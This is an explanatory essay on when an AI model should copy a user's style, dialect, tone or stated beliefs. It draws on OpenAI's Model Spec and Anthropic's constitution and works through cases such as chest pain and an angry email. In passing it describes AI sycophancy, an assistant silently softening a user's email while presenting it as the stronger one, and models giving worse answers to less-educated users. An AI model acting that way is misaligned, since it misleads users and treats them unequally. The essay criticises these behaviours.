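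Clinicians can watch a person's face, ask about their history and arrange to see them again. An assistant may have only the text and no way to follow up, so it could mistake a delusion for an ordinary dispute or keep acknowledging a person's fears long after it should have encouraged them to get help. A trial could give users either replies that acknowledge their distress and then become calmer, or replies that are calm from the start. It could then measure how they feel the next day as well as how much they liked the conversation.

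## Deciding when an assistant should not mirror

The tenant who writes at three in the morning needs an answer before anyone can run that trial, so the assistant has to choose a tone using the existing evidence. Developers publish some of the rules they train their models to follow, and these rules give partial guidance on tone, flattery and wellbeing.

### OpenAI's rules on style and opinion

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five aims: following what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and taking care over everyone affected. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

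OpenAI now deliberately leaves many details of style and personality open in its Model Spec, and expects users' preferences to settle them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the new edition with the one from August. OpenAI removed a section on style that included guidance on being warm, formatting text with headings and lists, and keeping spoken answers short.

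OpenAI treats opinions more strictly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't take one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. So it can give a one-sided argument to a tenant who writes "argue my side", but shouldn't treat "obviously he owes me the whole thing" as a request for one.

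OpenAI ranks its rules by how easily users can change them. In an earlier edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), some defaults change only when someone explicitly says so, while others, called guidelines, can also change because of context or the user's history. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentions it. OpenAI prefers to classify as many rules as possible as guidelines, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

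But the tenant who types "depsit" hasn't requested a style, unlike someone who asks the assistant to talk like a pirate. An assistant could read the misspelling as a cue about the reply the tenant wants or as a sign of haste, and the ranking of rules doesn't settle which. The new guidance on context favours caution. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model should remember users' stated preferences and corrections, but keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred. "This tenant likes short answers" is an inference if the only evidence is that the tenant sends short messages.

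### OpenAI's rules on flattery and regret

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new edition on two ways a model can fail a user. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" is least useful where people most need its abilities, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked facts or more time to think. It can raise these points when appropriate, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

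In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers it a mistake either to simply place the order, which ignores the earlier request, or to flatly refuse, which takes that request too far. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding.

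Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The cake example seems open to that criticism, since the user had asked for restraint. The case would be harder if the user had never asked for restraint but had complained of feeling ill after each of their last three desserts. The assistant shouldn't treat those complaints as an instruction, but it's unclear whether it should mention them.

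These rules describe OpenAI's aims. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October update widened the difference.

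In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic says that Claude can adapt its tone and style to the setting, or take on a different voice on request. Its values and personality should stay the same, as an actor's do. Anthropic also tells Claude not to flatter people or try to maximize engagement. It accepts that users may rely on Claude if they would endorse doing so on reflection, a condition close to this report's definition of need.

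This leaves Claude to judge which parts of its manner belong to its personality and which are only style. Warmth, for example, could be either. Mowshowitz raises a similar problem with OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI removed the sections "love humanity" and "be curious" as part of cutting the spec's style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a style.

### Adapt, stay constant or let users choose

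The best argument for having an assistant adapt its style to each user by default is that it helps people who never tell the assistant what they want. Someone with limited English may not know they can ask for simpler sentences, but an assistant that detects their limited English can use them right away.

The main objection to mirroring is that the assistant may misread the user without either of them finding out. Suppose someone writes short messages because typing hurts their hands. If they get short answers in return, they won't know that other people get fuller ones. Adapting can also fail to please users, as it did in Brandt and Wang's experiment with a companion chatbot.

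Another option is to give the assistant one stable character. This has the advantage that users can learn what its tone means. Suppose an assistant sounds urgent in 90% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones. An urgent reply then multiplies the odds of danger by:

0.9 / 0.1 = 9

Now suppose the assistant copies the user's tone, and an anxious user sounds urgent 90% of the time whether or not there is any danger. The ratio becomes 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, so the assistant's urgent tone is no evidence of danger, and the people who most need a second opinion would not get one from its tone.

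The objection to a single character is that whatever voice the developer picks will feel more natural to some users than to others. Anthropic's comparison with an actor is a partial answer. A doctor can explain a diagnosis simply to a child and technically to a colleague without becoming a different person or changing the diagnosis.

The remaining position is that users should set the style openly. They then know what they have chosen and can change it, and the assistant doesn't have to guess from their writing. Many of the Black Americans surveyed by Sandoval and colleagues wanted this control over dialect. But people don't always predict their own preferences well, and a setting can outlast the reason for it. Someone who turns warmth down for help with spreadsheets may forget that setting when they write about a death in the family.

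I think the facts, the recommendation and the level of concern should depend on the situation, not on how the user writes. The assistant can adapt its vocabulary and explanations without being asked if that helps the user understand, but the user should decide on dialect and other features tied to identity.

### Five questions before copying

The following procedure is this reference's own synthesis. It isn't a published standard, and nobody has tested it.

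1. **Who will read the text?** If it will go out under the user's name, start with how the user writes to that kind of reader. If the user will read it, their own writing is only weak evidence of what they want.
2. **Has the user said what they want?** Follow requests about style, including a request to be mirrored. A specific request made now outranks a general setting made earlier.
3. **What kind of feature is it?** It may be a habit of typing, a mark of identity, a sign of a passing state or a belief.
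4. **Would copying it change the content?** If it would remove a warning, alter the advice or endorse a claim, keep the content and copy only what is harmless.
5. **What does a wrong guess cost, and can the user see and undo it?** The higher the cost and the harder the mistake is to notice, the stronger the evidence should be.

The table gives a default for each kind of feature when the assistant is writing to the user and the user hasn't said what they want.

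| Feature | Example | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habit of typing | "depsit" | Understand it and reply in normal spelling |
| Mark of identity | "she late" | Understand it, and neither correct nor copy it |
| Passing state | "he is STEALING my deposit!!" | Acknowledge the anger without matching it |
| Belief | "obviously he owes me the whole thing" | Check whether it's true |

An assistant can't always tell what a feature of the user's writing means. All capitals might be a sign of anger, or the user might have left caps lock on. When the assistant can't tell, the harm a wrong guess could do matters more than which explanation is most likely.

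Suppose there is a probability *p* that the user would welcome copying. It brings a gain *g* if they would and a loss *l* if they wouldn't, and asking them first costs *c* in time and annoyance. Compared with an ordinary reply, which scores zero, the expected values are:

copying = pg − (1 − p)l

asking first = pg − c

In this table of invented values, *p* is always 0.6, so the user would probably welcome copying in every row.

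| Feature | g | l | c | Copying | Asking first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emoji in a casual chat | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Dialect | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| Tone in an emergency | 1 | 50 | 10 | −19.4 | −9.4 |

Copying is best for emoji, asking is best for dialect, and an ordinary reply is best in an emergency. The result for dialect assumes that asking is harmless, but "Would you like me to use African American English?" could make someone feel singled out. If that harm exceeds 1.2 points, an ordinary reply is better than asking. A setting that everyone can see avoids this problem.

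Being able to undo a mistake reduces the loss only if the user notices it. Suppose a mistake loses 6 points if it continues and 1 point if the user corrects it straight away. If 90% of users notice and correct it, the average loss is 1.5 points, but if only 10% do, it is 5.5. People will usually notice unwanted emoji, but they are much less likely to notice that an explanation of rent control is slanted towards their politics.

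### Chest pain and a furious email

Suppose someone types, "chest tight, left arm feels weird. prob nothing?" The assistant should reply, "Call emergency services now. This could be a heart attack. Don't drive yourself." The reply is about as short as the message, but only because the person needs to act quickly. The casual wording is a typing habit, but "prob nothing" also expresses a belief, and agreeing with it could be fatal. In experiments by Gourabathina and colleagues, uncertain wording was one of the changes that altered models' medical advice.

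A stated preference about style can still apply in an urgent warning. If the user has asked for one-sentence answers, the assistant can write, "Call emergency services now, because this could be a heart attack." But if the user has asked for jokes, the assistant should leave them out, because a joke could make the warning seem less serious.

Suppose someone pastes in an email to their employer that begins, "You people have lied to me for two years and I'm done", and asks the assistant to make it stronger. The employer will read this text, and the user has said what they want, so the assistant should write a stronger email. Its own comments to the user can stay calm.

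The assistant should also point out that the employer might read "I'm done" as a resignation, and ask whether the user means to resign. An angry email is one of OpenAI's examples of something a user might regret. The assistant could add a calmer version and suggest waiting until morning to choose between them. But it shouldn't quietly soften the email and present the result as the stronger one, because the user would be sending something different from what they asked for. If the assistant can send emails itself, it should leave this one as a draft until the user confirms, since neither can undo it once the employer has read it.

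### A lawyer and a language learner

A lawyer writes, "Draft an indemnity clause, New York law, usual carve-outs." The message is terse, but the clause has to be complete, and its readers include the client, the other side's lawyer and possibly a judge. The assistant should match the contract the clause will go into, rather than the lawyer's prompt or its own usual style, because using a different term for the same thing could suggest a different meaning.

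Within those limits, the assistant has reason to prefer short, direct sentences, since lawyers in the study by Martínez and colleagues generally rated plainer contracts higher. But some lawyers attach legal consequences to phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", so the assistant shouldn't remove one just to make the clause read better. If it thinks a phrase is unnecessary, it can keep the phrase and say so in a note. The note can be in ordinary prose and needn't explain what an indemnity is.

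日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's new value of care covers people who use or rely on the model's work, and includes following professional norms. When several approaches are acceptable and the user would probably want to compare them, the model should briefly explain the important trade-offs.

A language learner asks, "Yesterday I have went to bank. Is correct?" Copying the learner's grammar would set a bad example. A better reply is, "Almost! We say, 'Yesterday I went to the bank.' We use 'went' because 'yesterday' is a finished time." This corrects the grammar in words and sentences simple enough for the learner to follow.

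The assistant can correct this sentence because the learner asked about it. If the same person asked how to open a bank account, the grammar would be irrelevant, and some native speakers also say "I have went". The assistant could ask once whether they want corrections, then remember the answer. OpenAI's rules take a similar approach when a request conflicts with a skill the user has said they want to learn. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing the task over and working on it together. It shouldn't give an unwanted lecture when the user asks for help.

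### A request to agree

A user writes, "antibiotics work on flu, right? my brother says they dont, just tell me im right". This case is harder for the procedure because the user has said what they want, but they want the assistant to confirm a false belief.

The assistant could reply, "Your brother's right about this one, I'm afraid. Flu is caused by a virus, and antibiotics only work on bacteria. Doctors do sometimes prescribe them when someone with flu also gets a bacterial infection, which may be what you're thinking of." The tone is friendly and informal, which suits the message, and the last sentence gives the user a plausible reason for the mistake.

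The user can still ask for one-sided writing. If they were preparing for a debate, the assistant could help them make the best case for a position it thinks is wrong, because everyone involved would know it was an exercise. In this case, though, the user might take the assistant's agreement as medical advice, or use it to persuade the brother.

### The charge of paternalism

Someone could object that this procedure lets a machine decide what is good for people. Users are adults, and if they like answers that sound like them, a developer has no right to withhold those answers for their own good.

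One reply is that declining to copy someone's style is different from overriding a request. The tenant who types in lower case hasn't asked for lower-case answers, so answering with capital letters doesn't go against anything they said. If they write "talk like I do" and the assistant refuses, it is overriding a request and needs a much better reason.

That reply isn't enough. A developer can be paternalistic without refusing anything, for example by finding out that the tenant likes reassurance and then withholding it because the developer thinks bluntness would be better for them. So it matters how the assistant acts on its view of the tenant's needs. Telling them about the two months' rent gives them another fact, and they can still leave early. Refusing to draft the notice until they had read the lease would take the decision away from them.

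Mirroring can also be paternalistic. An assistant that gives a shorter, simpler explanation to someone who spells badly has decided, without telling them, how much they can handle. This can go badly wrong. In experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, models gave worse answers to users described as less educated. It is more respectful to give everyone the same facts and let them ask for less.

The charge is stronger when the user has made an informed request about tone. Suppose the tenant says, "I know you usually try to calm me down. Tonight I just want you to be angry with me." The assistant may expect this to make the tenant feel worse, but one evening of shared anger may be harmless or even comforting, and the tenant knows more about that than the assistant does. I'd let the assistant go along with the anger, but it shouldn't invent facts about the landlord, and it should stop if the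 tenant seems to be in danger. It should then explain why it stopped, so that the tenant can object.

In borderline cases, a developer should prefer measures that add information or slightly slow a decision over measures that remove an option.

### Asking, offering two versions and reversible defaults

Asking the user is often the simplest way to avoid both mirroring and paternalism, but an assistant that asked about style before every answer would be exhausting. A question is worth asking when the user can answer it and the answer would substantially change the reply or apply to many later ones. "Is this going to your manager or to a friend?" is better than the vague "Would you like a formal tone?" because it is easier to answer and gives the assistant more information.

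Offering two versions lets the user choose between actual texts, which a setting labelled "warm" doesn't. This works well for drafts, where the user can compare a firm email with a conciliatory one. But the user has more to read and may pick on impulse. When the assistant is answering a question, both versions need to contain the same facts. If the blunt answer mentions the two months' rent and the reassuring one doesn't, the tenant may unknowingly choose not to hear about the rent.

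With a reversible default, the assistant makes a reasonable choice and tells the user how to change it. For example, it could end its first reply to the language learner with "I've used simple English. Tell me if you'd like more detail." The user spends a few seconds reading this and doesn't have to answer.

This conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's guidance, which Mowshowitz summarizes as fitting remembered information into an answer silently or naturally where possible. That makes sense for a fact the user supplied, such as the city they live in, because announcing it every time would be tedious. It is riskier for a guess about what the user wants, because users can't easily correct a guess they haven't been told about. An assistant could mention a guess the first time it affects an answer, save it where the user can edit it, and delete it after a few months if the user never confirms it.

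Even a visible default needs care, because many people will never change it, as with the savings plans described by Beshears and colleagues. If dialect mirroring were on by default, many users who disliked it might put up with it or stop using the assistant. If it were off, some who wanted it might never find the switch. The assistant could tell every new user about the switch once, so that it doesn't single anyone out because of how they write.
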